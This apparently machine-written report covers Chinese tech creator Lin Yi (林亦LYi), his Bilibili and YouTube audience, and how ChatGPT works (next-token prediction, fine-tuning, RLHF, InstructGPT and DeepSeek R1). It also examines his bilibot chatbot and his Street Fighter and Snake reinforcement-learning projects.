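# Lin Yi (林亦LYi) and his Bilibili videos explaining ChatGPT

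## Lin Yi, his ChatGPT videos and their audience

Lin Yi (林亦) makes Chinese-language videos about technology under the name 林亦LYi, mainly on YouTube and Bilibili, one of China's largest video sites. He is not the actor Lin Yi (林一), whose name is spelled the same in Latin letters. He also shares code on GitHub as linyiLYi. Some of it runs large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to assign probabilities to the next token, which can be a character, a word or part of a word.

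His video explanations of ChatGPT are much harder to document than his code. Searches in late 2026 found no title, date, length, transcript or play count for any video in which he explains ChatGPT or language models, and no viewer comments or press reports about one. A search can easily miss a video, so this does not show that he made none, but this section cannot list titles or describe how people received them.

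The best public figures on his following come from YouTube. *林亦LYi YouTube Channel Stats*, a page by the video analytics company vidIQ, lists 223,000 subscribers, 157 videos and 14.82 million views on 17 April 2025. Lin Yi opened the channel in January 2018 and has averaged slightly under two videos a month, with a typical video running a little over thirteen minutes. The channel is listed under Education, with Hong Kong as its location. He describes himself as doing "a little bit of tech work" (做一点微小的科技工作) and says he uses the same account name on every platform.

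His YouTube videos average about 94,000 views each, but that is at best a rough guide. Daily views in the month before that date ranged from about 2,300 to about 56,000, and the figures don't link high-view days to particular videos. They also can't be scaled up to estimate his Bilibili audience, because mainland China blocks YouTube and the two sites reach largely different people.

In November 2023 someone built *数字林亦* ("Digital Lin Yi"), a customised version of ChatGPT that answered questions as his "digital avatar". It logged more than 900 chats and has since gone offline. Its listing credits only a "community builder" with a verified web domain or social account, so it is unclear whether Lin Yi made it himself. The builder loaded it with nine numbered text files, whose names give a better idea of his subjects. They cover cheating in shooter games, start-up experience, Arm and x86 chips,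 phone batteries, the future of the smartphone, why games get boring and an AI that plays Street Fighter. The suggested opening questions include "What is a game engine?" and why Apple's computers never built up a games ecosystem in the last century.

The files look like scripts from a numbered series, though the listing does not label them that way. If they are, and the numbers follow the order of release, a ChatGPT explainer from the winter of 2022–23 would probably fall a little below number 148, the Street Fighter file, and the set has no files between 140 and 148. Because the set has only nine files from a series that reached at least 162, the lack of one on ChatGPT is very weak evidence that Lin made no such video.

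In mid-2024, the popular projects on his GitHub profile, linyiLYi, included the Street Fighter program and a "simple toy demo" of a voice assistant that uses a language model. He also released bilibot, a chatbot fine-tuned on Bilibili users' comments. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates bilibot to May 2024.

### Bilibili and its counters

Bilibili first drew viewers with Japanese animation. According to 虎嗅's *B站盈利的代价* (2026), an article from the business site Huxiu on the downsides of Bilibili's profitability, fans could often watch the same series elsewhere but came back to Bilibili for the comments, fan-made remixes and danmaku, which are viewer comments that scroll across the picture at the moment they refer to. For years the company made most of its money from games, which brought in 83.4% of revenue in 2017. It added live streaming in 2014 and paid membership in 2016.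 By the third quarter of 2026 it had 24.7 million paying members and took in 8.3 billion yuan, about 3.1 billion of it from advertising. According to 虎嗅, the site depends on trust between users and uploaders, and its advertising business makes money from that trust.

Danmaku suit explainer videos especially well because each one is tied to a moment in the video, while an ordinary comment below it may respond to any part. A question sent at 6:40 refers to what the presenter was saying then, and a viewer who spots a mistake can flag it there for later viewers. Viewers who posted months apart appear to be watching together. But danmaku are short, which leaves little room for careful corrections.

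Every video page shows a row of counts. The example below comes from *本地部署全方位实测Unlimited-OCR-2！33亿参数能把复杂文档读到什么程度？*, a test of text-recognition software that another uploader, AI超元域, posted on 30 October 2026.

| Count | What the viewer did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plays | Opened the video | 3,601 |
| Danmaku | Sent a comment onto the picture | 5 |
| Likes | Pressed the like button | 159 |
| Coins | Gave the uploader one or two coins | 53 |
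| Favourites | Saved the video to a personal list | 154 |
| Shares | Passed the video on | 23 |

Coins come out of a limited balance and likes do not, so coins should be a firmer sign of approval, but Bilibili also rewards users for giving them. The coin dialog on a post by YuchenLiu (2026) offers ten experience points for giving a coin, up to fifty a day, so a user who wants the points has a reason to give coins whatever the video is like. Favourites suggest that people mean to come back to a video, which may be why the software test has nearly as many favourites as likes, but they don't show whether people do come back.

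None of these counts measures understanding. A video that wrongly said ChatGPT looks up each answer in a giant database could get as many plays, likes and coins as a correct one, because the claim is easy to follow and agrees with what many people already assume. The play count also doesn't show how much of the video a person watched. To find out what viewers learned, someone would have to question them before and after watching, preferably on a point the video never spells out, such as why the same prompt can produce two different replies.

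The counts do show large demand for this sort of material. Bilibili reported that videos and posts by AI developers now draw more than 17 million plays a day and that the number of such developers rose 87% in a year, according to *GitHub万星开发者批量入驻，B站加码亿级流量扶持AI开发者* (2026), from the technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿). The company released those numbers on 1 December 2026 while promoting a scheme to recruit more developers, so it had an incentive to choose flattering ones. By these figures, an explainer would also face a far more crowded field than in early 2023.

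### ChatGPT reaches China

ChatGPT quickly became famous worldwide, and the Chinese press covered it early. In *ChatGPT*, an English-language article for the Chinese news site Jiemian, Jiang and Li reported that more than a million people had used the bot within five days of its release, to write poems and songs, debug code and draft television scripts. They described pupils cheering the end of the essay, and journalists and programmers preparing to lose their jobs.

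In China, only a small circle talked about ChatGPT at first. In *ChatGPT能让TMT投资“借尸还魂”吗?*, an article asking whether ChatGPT could revive technology investing, the venture-capital reporter 刘 recalled hearing about it in December from a handful of enthusiasts. 刘 expected interest to fade, as it had with the metaverse and the audio app Clubhouse, but two months later ChatGPT was widely discussed.

Business news did much to spread interest in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT的幕后故事* (Kahn, 2023), a long profile of OpenAI, appeared in the Chinese edition of Fortune on 31 January 2023. An editor's note mentioned reports from the day before that the search company Baidu would launch a similar chatbot in March. Kahn compared ChatGPT to Netscape Navigator. Web browsers had existed since 1990, but most people began to explore the internet only when Netscape's arrived in 1994. On this view, the product had changed more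 than the underlying technology, which helps explain why so many people suddenly wanted to understand something researchers had been building for years.

Search interest then peaked on 7 February, as 胡 (2023) told an audience at Sichuan University a month later. Baidu announced its chatbot, 文心一言 (Ernie Bot), on the same day. Alibaba confirmed on 8 February that it was testing a chatbot internally, and by 27 February there were reports of a project team at Tencent. Many of the people searching at the peak may have wanted to know about Baidu, or about the new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine released at the same time, rather than how a chatbot works.

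刘 reported that shares in the security company 360 rose by the daily limit a week after the company said its technology could do only slightly better than GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Wang Huiwen, a former senior executive at the delivery company Meituan who described himself on his social-media profile as currently "learning artificial intelligence", had gathered more than $300 million in commitments for a Chinese rival to OpenAI.

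Most people in mainland China could not easily try ChatGPT because OpenAI did not offer it there. 刘 lists that restriction and the American ban on exports of advanced Nvidia chips as two main obstacles for Chinese companies building large models. Some people got around the restriction, but many others probably first saw ChatGPT in screenshots, articles and videos. This makes accuracy more important for anyone explaining it, because viewers who can't quickly check a claim in ChatGPT have to trust the uploader.

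By late February the technology press had already explained a fair amount about ChatGPT. 刘 wrote that people chasing the trend were attracted by the bot's tactful answers to open-ended questions. The industry noticed that one model could handle many tasks, whereas earlier AI companies had trained a new model for each. Xia Ling (夏令), an investor whom 刘 interviewed, considered GPT-3 in 2020 the real turning point and partly credited the ease of conversation to human feedback, which was added to the training later. Ji Yichao (季逸超), the founder of the search company Magi, attributed perhaps 40% of ChatGPT's success to algorithms and technique and the rest to engineering.

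Some of the coverage was critical. The Chinese model developer Zhipu told 刘 that ChatGPT made mistakes when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of wood weighs more, and attributed this to a lack of common-sense knowledge in its training. Dai Yusen, of the investment firm ZhenFund, said that it could not do mathematical calculation and that much of its output was wrong, but he compared the moment to the first two months after the iPhone's launch. These complaints were fair in early 2023. They have long ceased to apply to later models, so an explainer from that spring should be judged against the system available to its audience at the time.

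The work Lin Yi is known to have published in those months involved a different kind of AI. According to ecosyste.ms, he created the repository for his Street Fighter program on 27 March 2023, just under four months after ChatGPT's release.

### What Bilibili's viewers wrote about ChatGPT

*基于主题情感的ChatGPT用户在线评论分析*, a study of topics and emotions in users' comments, gives some evidence of how Bilibili users in general reacted to videos about ChatGPT. It draws on 3,568 comments that an automated program collected from related videos on the site. Nothing indicates that any of the videos were Lin Yi's, so the results describe the site's wider audience for ChatGPT videos rather than his own viewers.

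The team sorted the comments with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each comment as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Using only the words in each comment, the method looks for the set of topics that best explains which words appear together. Researchers choose the number of topics, then name each one after reading its most probable words. The team settled on four: where people use ChatGPT, what it can do technically, its effects on society, and the quality of what it writes. They then measured whether the comments in each topic leaned positive or negative, and mapped which words tended to appear together in the positive comments and in the negative ones.

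Commenters feared for jobs, doubted that ChatGPT's answers were accurate or true, and showed worrying signs of coming to depend on it. The doubts about accuracy matter most for an explainer, because a viewer who has seen ChatGPT invent a fact will want to know why, and an explanation of how it predicts text should include the reason.

It is less clear how reliable this picture is. LDA works best on long documents, and a ten-word comment contains little text for it to analyze. Software that scores emotion also tends to misread sarcasm, which is common on Bilibili. Few viewers comment, too. In the software test described above, viewers sent one danmaku for every 720 plays. Those who write have a joke, a grievance or a strong opinion, while someone who gets lost halfway through will more often close the tab. Even a complete set of comments on one of Lin Yi's videos would have the same bias,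 though the time stamps on its danmaku would show which sentences drew questions or objections.

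## Next-token prediction, training and human feedback, and how accurately he explains them

Judging the accuracy of Lin Yi's wording requires a transcript. But researchers have published most of the method behind ChatGPT, and other Chinese-language explanations from the same period show the kinds of mistakes that short accounts tend to contain.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. Li Xihan writes this as a loop of a few lines of code in his slides *简明的ChatGPT原理介绍* ("A Concise Introduction to ChatGPT", about 2023). When asked its name, his example model runs four times and produces "我" (I), "叫" (am called), "Bard" and the end marker.

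The vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a lecture for a general audience, Karpathy (2025) describes how engineers build one. They start with the 256 possible values of a byte, find a pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs very often, give that pair its own symbol, and repeat. GPT-4's list has 100,277 tokens, in which "hello world" is two tokens and "HELLO WORLD" is three. "Next word" is a fair simplification of "next token". It misleads mainly when a viewer wants to know why a model struggles with spelling, because the model receives "hello" as the single number 15339, not as five letters.

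A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1.

Chinese children learn Li Bai's line 床前明月光 ("Before my bed, the bright moonlight") at school. Given 床前明月, a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens might give a score of 4 to 光 (light), 2 to 夜 (night) and 1 to 下 (under). The vocabulary and scores are this report's own illustration.

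| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability | Loss if this token is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 光 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 夜 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 | 2.17 |
| 下 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 | 3.17 |

The last column is the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. For one token it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. For a passage of $T$ tokens, it is the average:

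$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here 光 is correct, so the loss is 0.17. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise the score of 光 and lower the other two. The push on each score equals the difference between the probability the model gave that character and the probability it should have given. That is 0.16 upward for 光, 0.11 downward for 夜 and 0.04 downward for 下. The push would be much larger if the model had favoured 下.

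The same prompt can also produce two different replies because the program chooses according to these probabilities. Hung-yi Lee, in *一堂課搞懂生成式人工智慧的原理*, a 2025 lecture on the principles of generative AI, compares the process to a word-chain game in which the program rolls dice to choose each link. Given the question "Which is Taiwan's highest mountain?", the dice may land on 玉, 是 or 答, which lead to "Jade Mountain", "It is Jade Mountain" and "The answer is Jade Mountain" respectively. Lee adds that the reply "sandwich" (三明治) is unlikely because 三 has a very low probability after that question. Li mentions that the program can instead always take the top score, which in principle gives the same reply every time.

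Much of ChatGPT's habit of making things up, which Bilibili's commenters complained about, comes from the same arithmetic. Softmax always assigns probabilities that add up to 1, whether or not the training text contained the answer. If the question is the name of Taiwan's highest mountain, nearly all of the probability can go to wordings of the right name. If the question is who was deputy mayor of a small town in 1987, the model may spread the probability thinly over dozens of plausible surnames, and the program picks one anyway. The model could also answer "I don't know", but training has to make that answer likely.

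A transformer, a type of network that dates from 2017, produces the scores. Li explains its central operation, attention, with fruit. An apple, a pear and a banana sit at (−2, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1), and someone at the origin looks towards the pear. The line of sight matches the pear's direction perfectly (1), the apple's closely (0.949) and the banana's less well (0.707), and the output mixes the three in those proportions. In the real network, learned matrices turn each token into a direction of gaze (the "query"), a position (the "key") and some content (the "value"). When the model processes 名字 (name), it can therefore draw on 你 (you) and 什么 (what) earlier in the sentence. The fruit example is a fair simplification. Its weights don't add up to 1, but Li fixes that two slides later by applying softmax to the matches.

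### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on an enormous amount of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the right answer. Karpathy shows the scale with FineWeb, a public dataset made by the company Hugging Face. It starts from a web archive that had indexed 2.7 billion pages by 2024. Hugging Face drops spam and adult sites, strips out the page code, keeps only pages that a classifier rates as more than 65% English, and removes duplicates and personal information. About 44 terabytes remain, or roughly 15 trillion tokens. The language filter affects Chinese users, because a model trained on little text in a language will usually be poor at it.

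OpenAI's GPT-3 shows what pretraining can do by itself. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, describes a network with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The researchers tested it without further training by putting the task, and sometimes a few solved examples, into the prompt. Li gives a simple example: "one chicken = 2 legs, two chickens = 4 legs, three chickens =". GPT-3 did well on many tasks this way, sometimes nearly matching systems fine-tuned for those tasks, but it did poorly on some datasets.

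Lin rightly puts the word "learning" in quotation marks when he describes this ability, because the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Telling viewers that ChatGPT learns from each conversation as it goes would be misleading, although a company may save the conversation and train a later model on it.

Pretraining also doesn't specifically train a model to be helpful. Given a quiz question, the model may answer it or write the next question, because quiz pages contain many questions.

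The fullest public account of how OpenAI dealt with this came ten months before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and had them write good answers to prompts. The prompts came from the contractors and from customers who had tried earlier versions. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers. This dataset was tiny compared with the pretraining text, and more than 96% of it was in English.

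Fine-tuning on prompts and good answers is still next-token prediction. The loss works as before, but the network now learns to imitate the people who wrote the examples. Lecture slides from the University of Utah call this "behavioral cloning". An explanation is wrong if it presents fine-tuning as the point where the model stops predicting text and starts understanding requests.

However, the model could get better at answering without getting better at predicting what the contractors would write. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on the examples sixteen times. After the first pass, its loss on demonstrations it hadn't trained on stopped improving and it began to overfit, but people still preferred the answers from versions with more training.

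### Learning from rankings

Written answers are expensive, and Li points out that they work poorly for open-ended requests such as "write a story about…". A good story that differs from the contractor's still gets a high loss. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two stories than to write one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this.

For each prompt, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of four gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives thirty-six. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. With $y_w$ as the answer that the contractor preferred and $y_l$ as the other one, the loss for a pair is

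$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

and the researchers averaged it over all the pairs from a prompt. This is softmax again, with two candidates. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the other 0.5, it puts the chance of the contractor's choice at 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, the loss would be 1.31. Only the gap counts, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. The researchers shifted the scale so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

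Li writes that people either score the outputs or compare them. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on comparisons, and contractors marked the finished models' answers from 1 to 7 during evaluation. "People marked its answers" is close enough for a short video, as long as viewers don't picture a person marking every answer during training.

The reward model does that job. In the reinforcement-learning step the language model receives one of about 31,000 prompts, writes a whole answer and gets the reward model's score for it. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is

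$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting. With $\beta$ at 0.1, say, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it used to be loses 0.23 from its score.

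The penalty is needed because the reward model only roughly copies human judgement. If it slightly favoured long, polite answers, a model trained to maximise its score without the penalty could end up writing nothing else. The human judgements are fairly noisy too, as contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%.

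Popularizers seldom mention that RLHF also made the model worse at some tasks, including reading-comprehension tests and French-to-English translation. The researchers recovered most of the lost performance by mixing pretraining text back in during this step.

### A small model against a large one

In the best-known InstructGPT result, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI tested this on prompts from customers whose prompts it had kept out of training. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. They chose the small InstructGPT model's answers over the baseline's more often than they chose plain GPT-3's.

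The prompts might have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for models of that kind. So the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and got much the same result. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. When the two models were the same size, contractors chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

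This is good evidence that human feedback makes a model more pleasant and useful to people like those who took part, but it doesn't show that the small model had more factual knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger InstructGPT models improved. When asked to use only a text in the prompt, InstructGPT models added invented information in 21% of answers, against 41% for GPT-3. That is roughly half the rate, so telling viewers that human feedback fixed the problem of made-up facts would be an overstatement.

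Ouyang and colleagues also note that these preferences were mostly those of the contractors and of the researchers who instructed them. Many explanations of RLHF describe the resulting models as "aligned with human values", which is a much broader claim.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said it had used the same general method as for InstructGPT, with some differences in how it collected the data. It published no paper on the chatbot and did not disclose the model's size, the pretraining text, the number of human comparisons or the strength of the drift penalty. One table row in Li's slides lists 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, the programming model Codex and GPT-3.5, the family behind the first ChatGPT. A viewer could easily take that as ChatGPT's size, and many people repeated it as fact in 2023. The numbers above are for InstructGPT, and an explainer who uses them for ChatGPT should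 say so.

### "It only predicts the next word"

This correctly describes how ChatGPT writes. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, starts with the same description and warns that the full story is more complex. But people often say it to suggest that nothing complicated can be going on inside ChatGPT. Li replies that a programmer also just keeps pressing the next key, and a writer just keeps writing the next word.

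That works against the inference, because producing text one piece at a time tells us very little about how each piece is chosen. But it doesn't show that the model is sophisticated either, since a monkey at a typewriter also presses one key at a time. The case for complexity has to rest on what a model must learn in order to predict well, and Lee's lecture goes in that direction. To continue 黄色的 ("yellow…"), a model needs some grammar, since a noun will probably follow. The question about Taiwan's mountain requires a fact. And to give a high probability to the right digits after "48,317 × 6,209 =", a model would need some process equivalent to multiplication, because that exact calculation is unlikely to be in its training text.

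The slogan is less accurate as a description of training. It fits pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but RLHF rewards complete answers, and the model can score well with wording that no contractor wrote. Ouyang and colleagues state that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Po (2026) overstates the point in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)* by telling students that early models "structurally lacked" the ability to serve a user's goals without heavy fine-tuning for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. It is accurate to say that ChatGPT writes by predicting one token after another, but it was misleading even in November 2022 to say that it was only ever trained to predict the next word.

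### What an explanation from 2023 leaves out

Lin's account of training ends with human feedback, as does the outline in *超越聊天机器人，走向通用人工智能*, which the linguist Yuan Yulin (2023) published in a Chinese linguistics journal. Both treat step-by-step reasoning as a prompting technique, in which the user adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" and the model writes out its working before answering.

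Since then developers have trained models to reason this way by default. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its model R1, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check. A program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known one, and runs tests on any code the model writes. This part of the training doesn't need human rankings or a reward model that predicts human preferences.

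DeepSeek's algorithm has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the rest of the group. Suppose four attempts out of sixteen are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a score of $(1-0.25)/0.43$, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely, including the working that led to the answer. If every attempt fails, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems have to be hard but within the model's ability to solve at least some of the time.

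R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning and some training on human preferences, so the older account is incomplete rather than wrong. MIT Sloan now notes alongside its own 2023 video on ChatGPT that the principles still hold but the technology has moved on. Karpathy's lecture, from the month after R1's release, has separate chapters on reinforcement learning and on R1 before its chapter on human feedback.

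Checkable rewards work for fewer tasks than human rankings do. No program can mark a condolence letter right or wrong, for example. A model also earns the full reward when it reaches the correct number by faulty reasoning.

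## What his published code demonstrates

Lin Yi has published code that other people can run for two of the training methods described above. His chatbot, bilibot, uses supervised fine-tuning, and his Street Fighter and Snake programs use reinforcement learning, but none of the three reproduces ChatGPT.

### bilibot, a chatbot trained on comments

Bilibot answers questions like a Bilibili commenter. Lin Yi put it on GitHub on 6 May 2024, and Ecosyste.ms' *bilibot* page reproduces his README. He made it by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter chat model, on users' comments with MLX, Apple's machine-learning software for its own chips.

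A chat model learns from prompts paired with answers, so comments have to be turned into pairs before they can be used for training. One way is to treat a comment as the prompt and a reply to it as the answer. This would work for "Is this phone worth 6,000 yuan?" followed by "You've got two kidneys, haven't you?", but not for a reply that only makes sense to someone watching the video. Lin Yi doesn't explain in the README how he made his pairs or how many he had. His training command runs 1,000 steps with 16 examples in each, so the model saw at most 16,000 different examples, and fewer if the program went through the data more than once. InstructGPT's fine-tuning set was a similar size.

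The command uses LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers, called matrices. If $W$ is one of these, ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in it. LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA$$

and trains only $B$ and $A$. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 in all, or one for every 256 in the original. Multiplying $B$ by $A$ still gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 grid, which is why the two can be added to $W$. $B$ normally starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before.

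The rank limits what training can change. When the matrix receives a list of 4,096 numbers, $A$ reduces it to eight, and $B$ expands those eight into a correction to the normal output. Lin Yi's command also restricts the additions to twelve of the model's layers. The command doesn't set a rank, so the program uses its default.

The savings reduce the memory needed for training. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat takes up 64 gigabytes. Training all of it with the usual method requires storing at least three more numbers per parameter, for a total of about 256 gigabytes. LoRA needs this extra storage only for the small matrices. A Cantonese project that used the same base model and Apple software ran on desktop and laptop Macs with 192 and 128 gigabytes of memory, according to AlphaNeural, a site that hosts a description of the project. Some individuals can afford these computers,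 though they are expensive.

After training, a second command computes $W + BA$ once and saves the result as an ordinary model, so the additions require no extra computation when the chatbot runs. A script then compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, for example, 64 gigabytes would shrink to about 16. Lin Yi notes that this makes the chatbot write much faster. The main reason is that the computer must reread the weights for every token, and smaller weights take less time to read. Compression also adds some rounding error to every weight.

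In the last stage, a script reads questions from a text file and produces a spoken dialogue using GPT-SoVITS, an open-source voice-cloning program. Paimon, a character from the video game Genshin Impact, asks the questions, and a copy of Lin Yi's own voice answers. Another Bilibili user trained the Paimon voice model. SourcePulse's *bilibot*, an automatic summary of the project, mentions only Paimon, but the README has commands for both voices.

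### Where the bad temper comes from

At least two parts of the system besides the training data could contribute to bilibot's insults.

Bilibot's irritable tone could come partly from its prompt and partly from the sample recording that sets the tone of Lin Yi's synthetic voice. Bilibot keeps its prompt templates in a separate folder. Kadins's *BiliBot*, a smaller chatbot built on Bilibot's data, puts an instruction before every question that asks the model to play a long-time Bilibili user and give a short, witty answer in an irritable style. A chat model without fine-tuning would probably be fairly rude if given the same instruction. The voice recording has a file name that begins with "angry", and in it he complains that a question is too stupid for him to know where to start, so even a polite answer might sound cross when spoken.

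The README reports no test of what the comments themselves added. One way to test this would be to put the same questions to the original Qwen model and to bilibot, with and without the instruction, and ask regular Bilibili users which answers sounded like the site. The Cantonese project offers some indirect evidence that the comments had an effect. Its developers report that fine-tuning on posts from LIHKG, a Hong Kong forum, strongly affected the model's tone and clearly improved its Cantonese. However, they were judging their own model, and Cantonese is a bigger change than sarcasm.

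A small addition to the weights can still plausibly change a model's style. Brevity and sarcasm work much the same way in answers about phones or exams, so one modest adjustment can affect nearly every answer. Facts are different, because learning the price of one phone doesn't help with the price of another. A viewer would be wrong to take bilibot as a lesson in teaching a model new knowledge, since its knowledge of phones comes almost entirely from Alibaba's training. The comments may also have added some false claims.

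Bilibot was trained to copy human comments, which is easy to mistake for RLHF because the comments might loosely be called feedback. Nobody compares two of bilibot's answers, and no reward model scores them. Training uses the ordinary loss for next-token prediction, so a dull reply counts as much as a brilliant one of the same length. To build an RLHF version, Lin Yi could have taken two replies to the same comment, treated the one with more likes as the winner, trained a reward model on many such pairs, and then used it for reinforcement learning. That version might well have been funnier, though early replies collect more likes because more people see them.

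### Street Fighter and one saved game

Lin Yi's most popular project is a program that plays Street Fighter II: Special Champion Edition, a fighting game from the 1990s. According to SourcePulse's *street-fighter-ai*, the program receives the colour picture on the screen and chooses which buttons to press, without a programmer telling it where the fighters are. One released model's name includes "ppo", "ryu" and "7000000_steps", which indicates that it plays the character Ryu and trained for seven million steps with PPO. OpenAI used the same algorithm in the last stage of training InstructGPT.

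The basic loop also resembles a chatbot's. A network turns the current picture into probabilities for different button presses, the program picks one, and the game produces a new picture. Training makes presses more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. Rewards often arrive late, since a jump may earn a reward only when the kick lands, so the algorithm also counts later rewards, usually at a discount. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a hit ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

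In a fighting game, the reward usually comes from the health bars. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that agents in *FightLadder*, their set of fighting-game tests from Princeton University, learned poorly when rewarded only for winning or losing the round. The researchers therefore gave points for damage dealt, took points away for damage received, and added a bonus or penalty at the end.

A reward like this can teach an agent to avoid fighting. Suppose a typical exchange of blows deals 10 points of damage and receives 12. If both count equally, fighting scores −2 and running away scores 0, so the agent learns to run away. If damage received counts only half, the same exchange scores +4. Lin Yi ran into this problem and used what he calls "penalty decay" to discourage the agent from avoiding combat. Judging by the name, it gradually reduces a penalty during training. Wang, Jiang and colleagues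 (2025), in *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, later trained evasive agents on purpose by rewarding them for keeping their distance, because they wanted to give human players opponents with different styles.

The seven-million-step model won the first round against the game's final boss every time, but every attempt began from the same saved game state. The README includes a warning about overfitting, in which a model learns the particular cases it trained on instead of a skill that carries over to others.

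The game software makes this worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the emulator (the program that imitates the old console) and the computer-controlled opponent are both deterministic, so the same button presses with the same timing and starting point always produce the same fight. An agent can therefore win by memorising a sequence of presses, without responding to its opponent. Wang and colleagues cite Lin Yi's project as proof that this happens. "Proof" is a bit strong for a project that wasn't set up as an experiment, but the explanation fits. If the agent always chose its most probable press, a hundred wins from that saved game would all be identical. If it instead chose presses at random according to their probabilities, the fights would vary and a perfect record would mean somewhat more, though still only against one boss from one position.

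A fairer test would change the opponent and the starting point. Li and colleagues trained an agent on the whole game, which has twelve computer-controlled characters of increasing difficulty, and matched it more often against those it was losing to. After about 200 million steps, the agent won nearly every fight but completed the full game in just over 60% of attempts. These results are consistent, because an agent that wins each fight 96% of the time has about a 61% chance of winning twelve in a row.

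Human opponents are harder still. Li and colleagues also trained agents against other learning agents, but people could beat these agents fairly consistently by defending and using a well-timed low kick. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent memorisation by having their agents spend 70% of training against earlier versions of themselves and 30% against the game's own characters. They also swapped the two sides' characters half the time. Their agents learned more varied styles but still struggled against opponents who attacked from a distance.

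### Two networks for Snake

Lin Yi then built an agent to play Snake, a game in which a snake moves around a grid, grows each time it eats and dies when it hits a wall or itself. In the README for *snake-ai*, he describes two versions. One uses a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every input connects to every unit of the next layer. The other uses a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes the same small filters over every part of an image. A CNN that has learned to recognise a dead end in one corner can recognise it in the others, whereas an MLP given the same image would have to learn to recognise it in each corner separately.

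Lin Yi says the CNN has the higher average score but gives neither score, so the size of its advantage is unknown. Unless the two versions had similar training and received the same information about the board, the comparison doesn't show that convolution helps. He doesn't specify the rewards either. In a typical Snake program, the agent gains points for food, loses them for dying, and decides only which way to turn. The README credits the CNN's design to a Nature paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*.

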